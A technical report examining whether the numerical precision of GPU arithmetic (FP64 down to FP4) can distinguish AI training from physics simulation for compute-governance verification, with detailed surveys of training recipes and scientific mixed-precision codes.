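# Telling AI training from physics simulation by the numerical precision a job uses

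## Number formats, arithmetic units and the classification problem

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number in a calculation. Programs that simulate physical systems, such as weather or the flow of air over a wing, have traditionally used 64 bits. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to fit a large body of data. Developers of large models do this with 16 or 8 bits per number, and lately with 4. Both kinds of program run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain registers that count events such as the instructions executed. An inspector might therefore hope to use the kind of arithmetic a machine is doing to tell whether it is training an AI model or simulating a physical system, without seeing the program.

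### Number formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give the scale, and the fraction bits give the digits. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits determine the unit roundoff, which is the largest relative error that rounding can introduce (Carson, 2026, *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*). The 64-bit format, FP64, has 11 exponent bits and 52 fraction bits. It can represent numbers up to about 10^308, and its unit roundoff is 2^−53, or about one part in 10^16, which is why FP64 is usually described as accurate to 16 decimal digits.

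Shorter formats trade range against accuracy, and the two common 16-bit formats differ in the balance between them. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU arithmetic, points out that this gives BF16 the same range as the 32-bit format FP32. But BF16 is less accurate than FP16. It cannot represent 257, for example, because its nearest values are 256 and 258. FP16 represents 257 exactly, but its largest value is 65,504. Exceeding a format's range is usually worse than losing accuracy, since overflow tends to make a computation fail entirely.

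| Format | Bits | Exponent / fraction bits | Decimal digits (approx.) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 / 52 | 16 | 10^308 |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 / 23 | 7 | 3 × 10^38 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 / 10 | 3 | 3 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 / 7 | 2 | 3 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 / 10 | 3 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 / 2 | under 1 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 / 3 | 1 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 / 1 | under 1 | 6 |
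| INT8 | 8 | none (whole numbers) | 2 | 127 |

Unlike the other formats, TF32 is not normally used to store data. Programs keep the numbers in memory as FP32, and the chip cuts off some of their fraction bits before a matrix multiplication (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024, *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*).

Apart from the sign, a number in the 4-bit format FP4 can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The format is still useful because a block of numbers shares a scale factor. In the industry's MX formats, 32 neighbouring numbers share one power of two, and each true value is the stored number times that power (Islam and Mikaitis, 2026, *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic*). MX also has an INT8 version. NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale, according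 to *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on testing low-precision GPU programs.

"Low precision" will mean 16 bits or fewer. That leaves FP32 and TF32 in a middle zone, belonging clearly to neither camp.

### Ordinary units, tensor units and memory

A GPU has more than one kind of arithmetic circuit. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies two individual numbers and adds a third. A tensor unit, which NVIDIA calls a Tensor Core, multiplies small matrices, such as 4 by 4 blocks, in a single instruction. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, any calculation that cannot be expressed in terms of matrix blocks, such as adding two lists of FP16 numbers element by element, runs on the ordinary units.

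Tensor units and ordinary arithmetic units can both work at low and high precision. Ordinary units can handle FP16, and tensor units on recent chips accept TF32 and FP64 as well as FP16 and INT8. A reading that a tensor unit was busy therefore does not show which format it used. A single tensor instruction can also use more than one format. In a typical training step, the unit multiplies FP16 inputs and adds the products in FP32. Tables of chip speeds label such an operation by its input format, in this case FP16.

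People accept the lower precision of short formats because they are faster. Dongarra and colleagues list peak rates for NVIDIA's H200, in trillions of operations per second: 33.5 for FP64 on ordinary units, 67 for FP64 on tensor units, 134 for FP16 on ordinary units and 989 for FP16 on tensor units. Going from FP64 to FP16 on the ordinary units raises the peak rate by a factor of four, and moving the FP16 work to the tensor units raises it by another factor of about seven.

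A program gets that second gain only if it spends its time on matrix multiplication. The standard form is the general matrix-matrix multiplication, or GEMM, which computes C = αAB + βC for matrices A, B and C and numbers α and β. If A has M rows and K columns and B has K rows and N columns, the product has M × N entries. Each entry takes K multiplications and K additions, for a total of 2 × M × N × K operations. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* calls GEMMs a fundamental building block of neural networks. In a basic layer, A holds the weights and B the incoming data. Some simulation codes use GEMMs just as heavily, usually the FP64 version, DGEMM. Multiplying two square matrices of 8,192 rows takes about 1.1 trillion operations in either kind of program. At peak rates, an H200 would need about a millisecond in FP16 and 16 milliseconds in FP64.

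Jobs often fall short of a chip's peak rate because they are memory-bound, meaning that the speed of moving data limits them. A calculation is memory-bound when its ratio of operations performed to bytes moved is lower than the chip's ratio of peak arithmetic rate to memory bandwidth. The chip's ratio is about 139 operations per byte for the tensor units of NVIDIA's older V100 working in FP16. The large square GEMM above performs 2,730 operations per byte, well over that threshold. Reducing one of its dimensions from 8,192 to 128 lowers the figure to 124, slightly below the threshold. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector always gives less than 1 operation per byte.

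A matrix-vector product is limited by memory bandwidth, so it can run as fast as the machine allows while the arithmetic units look nearly idle to anyone monitoring them. The V100 moves about 900 billion bytes per second, so an FP16 product can use less than 1% of the tensor units' capacity. In FP64 each number takes four times the bytes, and the same product would use about 3% of the ordinary FP64 units' capacity.

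### Telling jobs apart without reading them

Distinguishing AI training from physics simulation matters because of proposals to limit the training of very large AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is among the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require a report and written approval from on-site inspectors for runs above 10^22. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility.

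The draft defines such clusters by their hardware, so it covers scientific machines as well as those of AI companies. The exascale supercomputer JUPITER, for example, uses the H100. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that almost half of the machines on the November 2025 TOP500 list of supercomputers have hardware for low-precision matrix multiplication. Dongarra and colleagues observe that the same systems often run AI and traditional scientific applications side by side. An inventory of chips therefore shows what a site could run, but finding out what it is running requires some way of classifying jobs.

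An inspector could classify a job by reading its code, or by re-running part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and checking whether the results match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats re-running as an important tool but calls its need for code access a major downside. In a world tense enough to need such verification, model code and weights could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. Simulation code can be sensitive too. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest computers, belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads, and it is hard to imagine the laboratory giving a foreign inspector its source code to prove that it is not training an AI model. Commercial computing providers have a milder version of the problem, since their contracts generally bar them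 from looking at customers' data unless the law or system maintenance requires it.

Signals that reveal a job's type and little else are therefore of interest. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that computing providers could do this sorting for regulators, largely with data they already hold. Their first step is to check whether a job involves AI at all, because graphics and scientific programs sometimes use the same chips. They wrote that these categories "can likely be differentiated using observable properties of the workload", and referred readers to an appendix for the properties.

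One row of that appendix proposes performance counters broken down by number format, on the grounds that lower precision is common in AI work and so separates it from most scientific computing, "and possibly gaming". It adds that the counters directly measure how many operations a job used. Existing tools can collect the readings, though with difficulty where the customer rents the bare machine and controls all its software. Monitoring a single customer this closely would be unusual, and the provider would have to state this explicitly in its terms of service. The appendix lists evasion as possible with a "moderate" loss of efficiency, compared with "substantial" penalties for disguising a job's power draw, which places precision among the signals that are easier to evade.

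The row cites no measurements. Heim and colleagues do report experiments with other kinds of data, including classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on a collection of jobs from an MIT supercomputer. But those classifiers were distinguishing between AI jobs with ten different model architectures, which is a different task from distinguishing neural networks from fluid dynamics. Other studies of high-performance computing jobs reached similar accuracy. Heim and colleagues were wary of applying these results to real data centres. The experimenters had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations and with more uniform software than customers would use, and even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. At a centre that runs 10,000 harmless jobs a month, that rate would produce 500 false alarms.

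Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list as unsolved the problem of reliably classifying jobs as training, inference (running a finished model) or non-AI work, for example from signatures in processor utilization. They distinguish between classifying jobs while preserving the customer's privacy and classifying them when the customer adds noise to the signal or spreads the job over several accounts to evade classification. They also note that any technique would have to keep up with changes in hardware, software and algorithms. This may be the most troublesome requirement for a method based on precision, because the signal depends on what chip designers choose to build. Two experiments have since tried other signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses routine GPU readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in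 *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, use a probe on the hardware.

### What precision could answer in principle

A counter that sorts operations by format would give a job's precision mix, meaning the share of its arithmetic done in each format. The inspector wants to know the job's purpose, and in several cases the precision mix is not a reliable guide to it.

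Inference also runs in low precision, so the mix of precisions is a poor guide to whether an AI job is training a model or using one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions numerical precision as a speculative way to make that distinction, but warns that many such signals look easy to fake for a state willing to train, say, 20% more slowly. Identifying a job as AI also would not show that it is forbidden. The draft treaty allows exceptions for medical and self-driving systems, and training a large medical model would involve much the same arithmetic as training a large chatbot. Some ordinary numerical work uses low precision as well, and a rule that equated low precision with AI would flag it. For example, one benchmark requires solving a huge system of equations to FP64 accuracy but allows much of the work to be done in shorter formats. By Carson's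 figures, El Capitan runs about nine times as fast on it as on the traditional FP64 version.

Evidence in the other direction is stronger. A job that does nearly all its arithmetic on FP64 circuits is unlikely to be a serious training run, because on an H200 it would give up a factor of about 15 in peak speed. Intermediate formats weaken this inference a little. On NVIDIA's A100, TF32 runs at half the rate of FP16 (156 against 312 trillion operations per second), so a developer could train in TF32 for roughly twice the computing time, and the job would not count as low precision if the definition covers only formats of 16 bits or fewer.

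The counters can also limit how large a training run could have been, without any guess about the job's purpose. Heim and colleagues point out that the total computation a customer has consumed is an upper bound on the size of any single job within it. The same reasoning applies to each number format. If the counters record 10^20 low-precision operations, the job cannot have been a low-precision training run of 10^22 operations. This test requires only that the counts be accurate and complete. To be complete, they must cover all the jobs that might be pieces of one run and include TF32, FP32 and FP64 operations, since a developer willing to train more slowly could have used those formats instead.

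## The formats used in AI training

Training a large language model means repeating one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program then adjusts the weights so that the model would predict those tokens slightly better. Developers run most of this arithmetic in low precision but never all of it, so anyone hoping to recognise training by its precision mix needs to know how much runs in higher precision.

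### One training step

A language model is largely a stack of linear layers, each with its own matrix of weights, W. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its incoming data, X, by W and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the program compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were.

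The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a number changed slightly. A linear layer multiplies the gradient from the layer above by its weights W to get the gradient for the layer below, and by its input X to get the gradient for W. It therefore needs three GEMMs per step, one forward and two backward.

These three GEMMs are the operations that developers move to short formats. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes running all three in FP8 to train a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters (weights). NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes running them in FP4, except in a few sensitive layers.

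The step ends with the optimizer update, which changes the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight. The update is computed element by element, so it runs on the ordinary units.

| Part of the step | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
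|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the three GEMMs | FP8 | FP4, with about 15% of layers in BF16 |
| Sums inside the GEMMs | about 14 bits, then FP32 | FP32 |
| Attention, normalization, embeddings, output layer | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 |
| Stored weights and accumulated gradients | FP32 | FP32 |
| Adam's running averages | BF16 | FP32 |

The "14 bits" entry is specific to NVIDIA's Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100 and H200. Their tensor units keep only about 14 bits when they add up FP8 products. DeepSeek's engineers multiplied two random matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096 and found errors of up to nearly 2%. To fix this, they copied the partial sums to the ordinary units after every 128 elements and finished the addition there in FP32. This requires roughly one FP32 multiply-add for every 128 in FP8, or a little under 1% of the arithmetic.

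Neither recipe uses FP64. Most people write training programs in Python, which stores ordinary decimals in 64 bits, so a program may well compute its learning rate in FP64. But this takes only a handful of operations per step, and they run on the host processor rather than the GPU.

### Why training tolerates rounding errors

Each training step makes a noisy estimate of the gradient from one batch of text, and later steps correct earlier ones. Small rounding errors mostly add more noise of the same kind. They damage training when they are consistently biased in one direction, because they then accumulate over thousands of steps instead of averaging out.

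Suppose a gradient comes to 2.2 on the FP4 scale, where the neighbouring values are 2 and 3. Rounding to the nearest value always gives 2, which is 0.2 too low. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with 20% probability and 2 otherwise. The typical error is larger, but the results average exactly 2.2. NVIDIA's FP4 recipe uses stochastic rounding for gradients and ordinary rounding for weights and the data passing between layers. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues tested a newer way of removing rounding bias and found no clear benefit in extending it from the gradients to the other numbers in the backward pass.

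The stored weights need more precision because updates are tiny compared with the weights they change. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1 and rounding to the nearest value gives 1 again. A thousand such updates should double the weight, but they would leave it unchanged. In FP32 the gap is about a ten-millionth, so the updates are not lost to rounding. Both recipes therefore keep an FP32 copy of the weights and round a fresh low-precision copy from it for the GEMMs.

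Outliers also make FP4 less accurate. If the largest number in a block of 16 is 60, the shared scale factor has to be about 10, so anything smaller than 2.5 rounds to zero. NVIDIA's engineers reduce the problem with a Hadamard transform, which replaces each group of 16 numbers with sums and differences of all 16 and so spreads a large value over the whole group. Applying the same transform to both matrices in a multiplication leaves their product unchanged except for rounding.

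On present evidence, a serious FP4 training run will also use a good deal of BF16. In NVIDIA's experiments, training diverged (the loss climbed instead of falling) when every linear layer used FP4, and the last few layers were responsible. Agrusa and colleagues combined the best available techniques, but their 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens with every layer in FP4. It trained stably to a trillion tokens with the last 15% of layers in BF16.

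### Counting the operations

In a GEMM, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so with three GEMMs, a training step takes about 6 operations per weight per token. Regulators count the same way in an official example reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is 6 times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

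For a model with 70 billion parameters and 4 million tokens per step, the matrix products take

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 operations.

Adam's update takes about 15 operations per parameter, regardless of the number of tokens. That totals about 10^12 operations, less than a millionth of the arithmetic.

The Adam update takes a larger share of the time than of the operations because it is memory-bound. For its 15 operations on each weight, it moves about 30 bytes, or two bytes per operation. It reads the weight, the gradient and both averages in FP32, then writes back the weight and both averages, plus a 16-bit copy of the weight. An H200 can do about 200 FP16 operations on its tensor units in the time it takes to move one byte, so an optimizer operation takes about 400 times as long as one in a GEMM. At peak rates, and ignoring communication between chips, the update would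 take about 0.03% of the step.

It would be wrong to conclude that all the work outside the GEMMs is this small. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, profiled one layer of BERT, an early language model, on V100 chips:

| Type of work | Share of operations | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalization | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-by-element work | 0.03% | 13.5% |

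Both the model and the chip are old, and the wider layers of current models should push the matrix share of operations even higher. But the "under a millionth" figure covers only the Adam update. A more realistic allowance for all arithmetic above 16 bits is a few tenths of a percent, or about 1% for FP8 training on Hopper with DeepSeek's fix. The choice of measure also matters, because the table shows that matrix multiplication made up almost all of the BERT layer's operations but less than two-thirds of its running time.

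The count for Adam does not apply to Muon, a newer optimizer used to train the open models Kimi K2 and GLM-5, because Muon multiplies matrices during the update itself. When NVIDIA trained Kimi K2 with Muon, each chip sustained 1,080 trillion operations per second, and Muon accounted for 51 trillion of them, or about 5%. This share looks high compared with a rule of thumb in the blog post *Muon Optimizer Newton-Schulz Orthogonalized Momentum*. The post bounds the extra work at T × m / B for T iterations, a model of width m and a batch of B tokens, and puts it at under 1% in practice.

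The gap probably arises because Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The optimizer has to update every expert, but each one has processed only a fraction of the batch. In the larger model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each token goes to 6 of 384 experts, batches reach 94.4 million tokens, and Muon runs for 10 iterations on expert matrices whose shorter side is 3,072. Each expert then sees about 1.5 million tokens per batch, and the rule gives about 2%. This does not weaken the low-precision signal, because DeepSeek found that Muon's matrix products remain stable in BF16.

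### From FP32 to FP4

Developers once trained neural networks mainly in FP32. When they moved to FP16, many gradients were too small for the format's narrow range and became zero. Developers fixed this by multiplying the loss by a large constant, which scales up all the gradients, but they had to find a constant that worked for each network.

*A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) showed that BF16, which has the same range as FP32, removed the need for this. The team trained networks for images, speech, translation and recommendations without changing any settings, and matched FP32 results. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 75.7% accuracy in both formats. The team rounded each number to BF16 but did all the arithmetic with ordinary FP32 operations, so a counter would have recorded an FP32 job.

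*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes training as moving from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit formats between 2019 and early 2025. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was the first open-source large model trained with FP8, an 8-bit format. In DeepSeek's trials on two smaller models over about a trillion tokens, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16, a 16-bit format. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which covers one of the main software libraries for large training runs, still calls BF16 standard practice and describes FP8 and FP4 as a more aggressive step.

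FP4 went from experiment to large-scale use in about a year. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Its loss was less than 1% above that of the same model trained in FP8 for most of the run, and slightly more than 1.5% above it near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%, although the FP4 model did somewhat worse at coding. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reported FP4 training of a 120-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) of a 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion.

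Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, more than six times the ceiling in the draft treaty on superintelligence. So FP4 training already happens at a scale that such a treaty would prohibit.

To estimate how much FP4 had reduced Ultra's quality, NVIDIA's engineers copied the model at three points in the run and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The gap in loss between these copies and the FP4 run averaged less than 0.4%. A full BF16 run would have given stronger evidence, but it would be very expensive at this size. When Ultra's training later became unstable, switching to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that FP4 was not the cause.

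A run like this shows up as a mix of FP4 and higher-precision formats. In Nemotron 3 Super, most linear layers use NVFP4, one type of layer uses 8-bit numbers, and the attention projections, the embeddings and the last 15% of the network use BF16. DeepSeek-V4 is harder to classify because, in the later stages of training, its expert weights had FP4 accuracy but the arithmetic was FP8. DeepSeek's engineers rounded these weights to FP4 so that the finished model would work well in that format, then converted them back to FP8 before multiplying.

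It is hard to tell how many other developers train in FP4. Most of the large public examples come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips and so has an interest in showing that the format works. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) mentions rumours that OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-120B in FP4, but there is no public documentation of the training settings.

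There are also practical reasons to hold back. On paper, the tensor units of NVIDIA's GB200 run FP4 four times as fast as BF16. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured much smaller gains when training an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 |
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's standard software | 27,600 |
| FP4 with Hu's fastest custom software | 37,900 |

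Computing scale factors, packing the 4-bit values and moving data use up most of the rest of the theoretical gain. FP4 also slightly reduces model quality. One of Hu's fast FP4 methods finished with a loss 2.11% above BF16, while a slower one, which kept the last four blocks of the network in BF16, finished 0.87% above. A developer could reasonably choose BF16, FP8 or FP4, so a rule for recognising training would have to treat them as one group. The group should probably include INT8 as well, since Agrusa and colleagues list several research methods for training in 8-bit integers.

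### Networks trained in FP32 or FP64

Some scientific networks need higher precision. The best known are machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Chemists and materials scientists use them inside simulations in place of much slower quantum-mechanical calculations. A simulation may apply the predicted forces over millions of time steps, so small errors can make the simulated material slowly gain or lose energy.

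FP32 is also poorly suited to the energies, because the differences that matter are tiny compared with the totals. FP32 numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so if a structure has a total energy of 10,000 electronvolts, FP32 cannot represent a change much smaller than 0.001 electronvolts. Researchers care about differences of about that size when they compare two arrangements of the same atoms. Two widely used open-source programs, DeePMD-kit and MACE, train in FP64 by default but also offer FP32.

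These training runs are small. MACE-MP-0, a general-purpose potential from 2023, has roughly 5 million parameters and took a few thousand A100-hours to train. An A100 peaks at 19.5 trillion operations per second both in FP32 on its ordinary units and in FP64 on its tensor units. At that rate, 3,000 hours allows at most about 2 × 10^20 operations, a fiftieth of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. An inspector who treated FP64 as a sign of physics simulation would misclassify the job, but would not miss a run that the treaty covers. Newer potentials can be much larger, so this margin may shrink.

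### Inference uses the same formats

Inference can gain at least as much from short formats as training can. Generating text for one user mostly involves matrix-vector products, which are memory-bound, so halving the size of the weights can nearly double the speed. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA converted the finished Super model to NVFP4 and measured 2.43 times the throughput of the BF16 version on an interactive workload. The converted model kept a median of 99.62% of the original's accuracy across 36 benchmarks.

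Inference often uses shorter formats than training, since it has no gradients to preserve. For example, a company can train a model in BF16 and serve it in FP4. But NVIDIA both trained and released Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4, and training can even use a shorter format than inference. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments with reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. The researchers generated the answers in FP8 and used NVFP4 training for the weight updates. Their results were within 2% of those from using BF16 throughout.

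Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because generating answers is inference done during a training run. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same FP4 weights to generate answers during training as it does to serve customers, so that the model behaves identically in both. The optimizer update occurs only in training and might be visible in a chip's power draw, but with Adam it is far too small a share of the arithmetic to stand out in the mix of precisions.

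## The formats used in physics simulation

Training tolerates rounding errors because later steps correct earlier ones. In a simulation, early errors often stay in the calculation, and some calculations magnify them, so scientific programmers have traditionally used FP64 throughout. This also spared them from having to think about rounding, for a modest loss of speed. Kashi, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that FP64 used to run at about half the speed of FP32 on almost any program. Tensor units have made that loss much larger for some programs, and researchers have been finding out which parts of a simulation need 64 bits.

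### Why FP64 is the default

Many simulations repeatedly solve systems of linear equations, written Ax = b. The matrix A describes how the parts of the physical system affect each other, b holds the known quantities, and x holds the unknowns. The condition number of A measures how strongly x reacts to small changes in A or b. The lecture notes *Error bounds for linear algebra, condition numbers, matrix norms, etc* give the standard rule for a carefully computed solution:

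relative error ≈ condition number × unit roundoff.

For a problem with a condition number of 10^8, FP64's unit roundoff of about 10^−16 leads to a relative error of about 10^−8, so the answer has eight correct digits. FP32's unit roundoff of about 6 × 10^−8 leads to a relative error of about 6. The error can be several times as large as the answer, so none of the digits are reliable.

A system of two equations is enough to show the problem:

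x + y = 2

x + 1.00000001y = 2.00000001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1, and the condition number is about 4 × 10^8. FP32 cannot represent 1.00000001 or 2.00000001, so the computer rounds them to 1 and 2. The two equations become identical, so x = 0, y = 2 satisfies them just as well as the true solution. FP64 keeps the equations distinct and gets about seven digits right.

The rule describes roughly the worst case, and many systems have much smaller condition numbers. But a programmer often doesn't know the condition number in advance, and it can change during a run, so programmers use FP64 partly as a precaution.

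Rounding errors can also build up in simulations that run for many time steps. Cheedela, Koldunov and colleagues (2026), in *FESOM2.8 in single precision*, converted a global ocean model to FP32 and simulated 60 years in about 2.1 million 15-minute steps. Seawater has a salinity of about 35 units, and neighbouring FP32 numbers near 35 are 0.0000038 apart. When a step changed the salinity by less than that, rounding removed some or all of the change. BF16 weights lose small training updates in the same way. The first FP32 version steadily lost salt, and its ocean ended with 129 zettajoules (129 × 10^21 joules) less heat than the FP64 version. Two FP64 runs with slightly different starting temperatures differed by only 1.0 zettajoule.

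These errors violated conservation laws. Salt that leaves one cell of the model's grid has to enter a neighbouring cell, so the program subtracts each flow from one cell and adds it to the other. Exact arithmetic would keep the total the same, but if the program rounds the two results differently, a little salt appears or disappears at every step. Cheedela and colleagues distinguish this from the ordinary effect of chaos, in which rounding differences send two simulations along different paths without making either climate less realistic. Shorter time steps make the error worse, because each step's changes shrink while the gaps between FP32 numbers stay the same.

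To fix this, the team computed only certain sums and the thicknesses of the ocean layers in 64 bits, and carried the rounding error of each salinity or temperature update into the next one. The heat difference fell to at most 1.5 zettajoules. These changes added at most 8% to the running time, and the model still ran 1.35 times as fast as in FP64. Long climate runs are one of the better arguments for FP64, yet this model needed little of it.

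### Weather and fluid flow

Weather forecasters moved to FP32 earlier. A forecast covers days or weeks, so small biases have less time to build up, and rounding errors are usually much smaller than errors in the observations and the model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) switched its main forecasts to FP32 in May 2021. According to ECMWF's *Forecast upgrade innovates on single precision and ensemble resolution*, the change had a negligible effect on the forecasts and freed about 40% of the computing power. ECMWF used that power to increase its ensemble forecasts from 91 atmospheric layers to 137, which made them more accurate. It kept FP64 for computing the initial conditions and for a few processes, such as matrix inversion.

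An inspector who took the absence of FP64 as a sign of AI would misclassify a simulation that runs in FP32. The mistake is avoidable because FP32 is not low precision and these programs have little use for tensor units. Cheedela and colleagues explain that the loops of an ocean model contain no dense matrix products (products of matrices with few zeros), and that memory bandwidth limits their speed. Switching from FP64 to FP32 halves the data to be moved, so it can at most roughly double the speed. On A100 GPUs, the team measured gains of only 5% to 27%.

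Going below 32 bits is riskier. Kashi and colleagues describe a simulation of spacecraft exhaust on the Frontier supercomputer in which FP32 and FP64 gave the same qualitative picture, while FP16 produced larger plumes and some unphysical artifacts. But one group successfully ran a simplified model of atmospheric and ocean flow in FP16 on a Fujitsu processor, 3.6 times as fast as in FP64, after rescaling the variables and compensating for rounding errors in the sums.

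Some simulation programs store numbers in FP16 to reduce memory traffic but calculate in FP32. Researchers have done this with the lattice Boltzmann method, which represents a fluid as populations of particles moving between grid points. A counter of arithmetic instructions would record such a job as FP32.

### Molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics programs, which repeatedly calculate the forces between atoms and move each atom a tiny distance, have long mixed precisions. GROMACS, one of the most widely used, has a mixed-precision version that stores positions, velocities and forces in FP32, according to *Definitions and Units* in its manual. It reserves FP64 for critical quantities such as the virial, a sum used to calculate pressure.

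In a simulation of atoms, each force between two atoms can be slightly wrong, but the sum of many forces has to be accurate. *Highly accelerated simulations of glassy dynamics using GPUs* (2009) reports that the total energy in an FP32 simulation, which should have stayed constant, drifted by about 0.1% over ten million steps. Using pairs of FP32 numbers to hold extra digits in the sums and position updates reduced the drift by a factor of three to seven.

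A program can also do the accurate sums in integers instead of floating point. *Tinker-HP* (2020) describes a molecular dynamics program that calculates the force between each pair of atoms in FP32, converts it to a 64-bit integer and adds up the integers. Thirty-four of the bits hold the fraction, so the smallest step is about 6 × 10^−11 of the program's unit of force. The developers chose this partly to avoid FP64 instructions, which are slow on consumer GPUs. A counter would therefore show FP32 and integer operations but little FP64. The method is older than GPU computing. *N-Body Simulations on GPUs* (2007) notes that GRAPE-6, a special-purpose computer for simulating gravity, added up accelerations in 64-bit fixed point and did most other arithmetic with 29 to 36 bits.

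Machine-learned interatomic potentials bring neural networks into physics simulations, so part of the simulation's arithmetic is ordinary AI inference, including GEMMs. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) compares three versions of such a program against quantum-mechanical calculations. Running the networks in FP32 and everything else in FP64 left the errors unchanged. Moving the GEMMs of one network layer to FP16 raised the energy error from 0.0016 to 0.0040 electronvolts per atom but did not change the force error.

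### Lattice quantum chromodynamics

Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of quarks and of the gluons that bind them. Physicists simulate it on a four-dimensional grid, or lattice, and spend most of the computing time solving very large systems of linear equations. They have used 16-bit numbers for this since before the deep-learning boom. *Solving Lattice QCD systems of equations using mixed precision solvers on GPUs* (2009) reports a half-precision solver that was 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the FP64 version.

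The usual method has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop finds an approximate solution in low precision, and the outer loop measures the remaining error in FP64 and passes it back to the inner loop. Kanamori, Matsufuru and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed precision solvers with half-precision floating point numbers for Lattice QCD*, tested this on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku with an inner loop in FP16. Their first version took 5,518 matrix-vector products to reach an answer that FP64 reached in 775, because as the solver converged, its numbers became too small for FP16 and turned into zeros. The team then multiplied the shrinking vectors by a scale factor to keep them in range, much as AI developers scale up the loss when training in FP16.

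| Solver | Matrix-vector products in the main or inner loop | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 only | 775 | 1.39 |
| FP32 inside FP64 | 919 | 0.92 |
| FP16 inside FP64, with rescaling | 858 | 0.46 |

The rescaled solver needed eight passes of the outer loop, each with one FP64 matrix-vector product. About 99% of its matrix-vector products were therefore in FP16, which is close to the precision mix of a training run, but the result was still accurate to FP64 standards.

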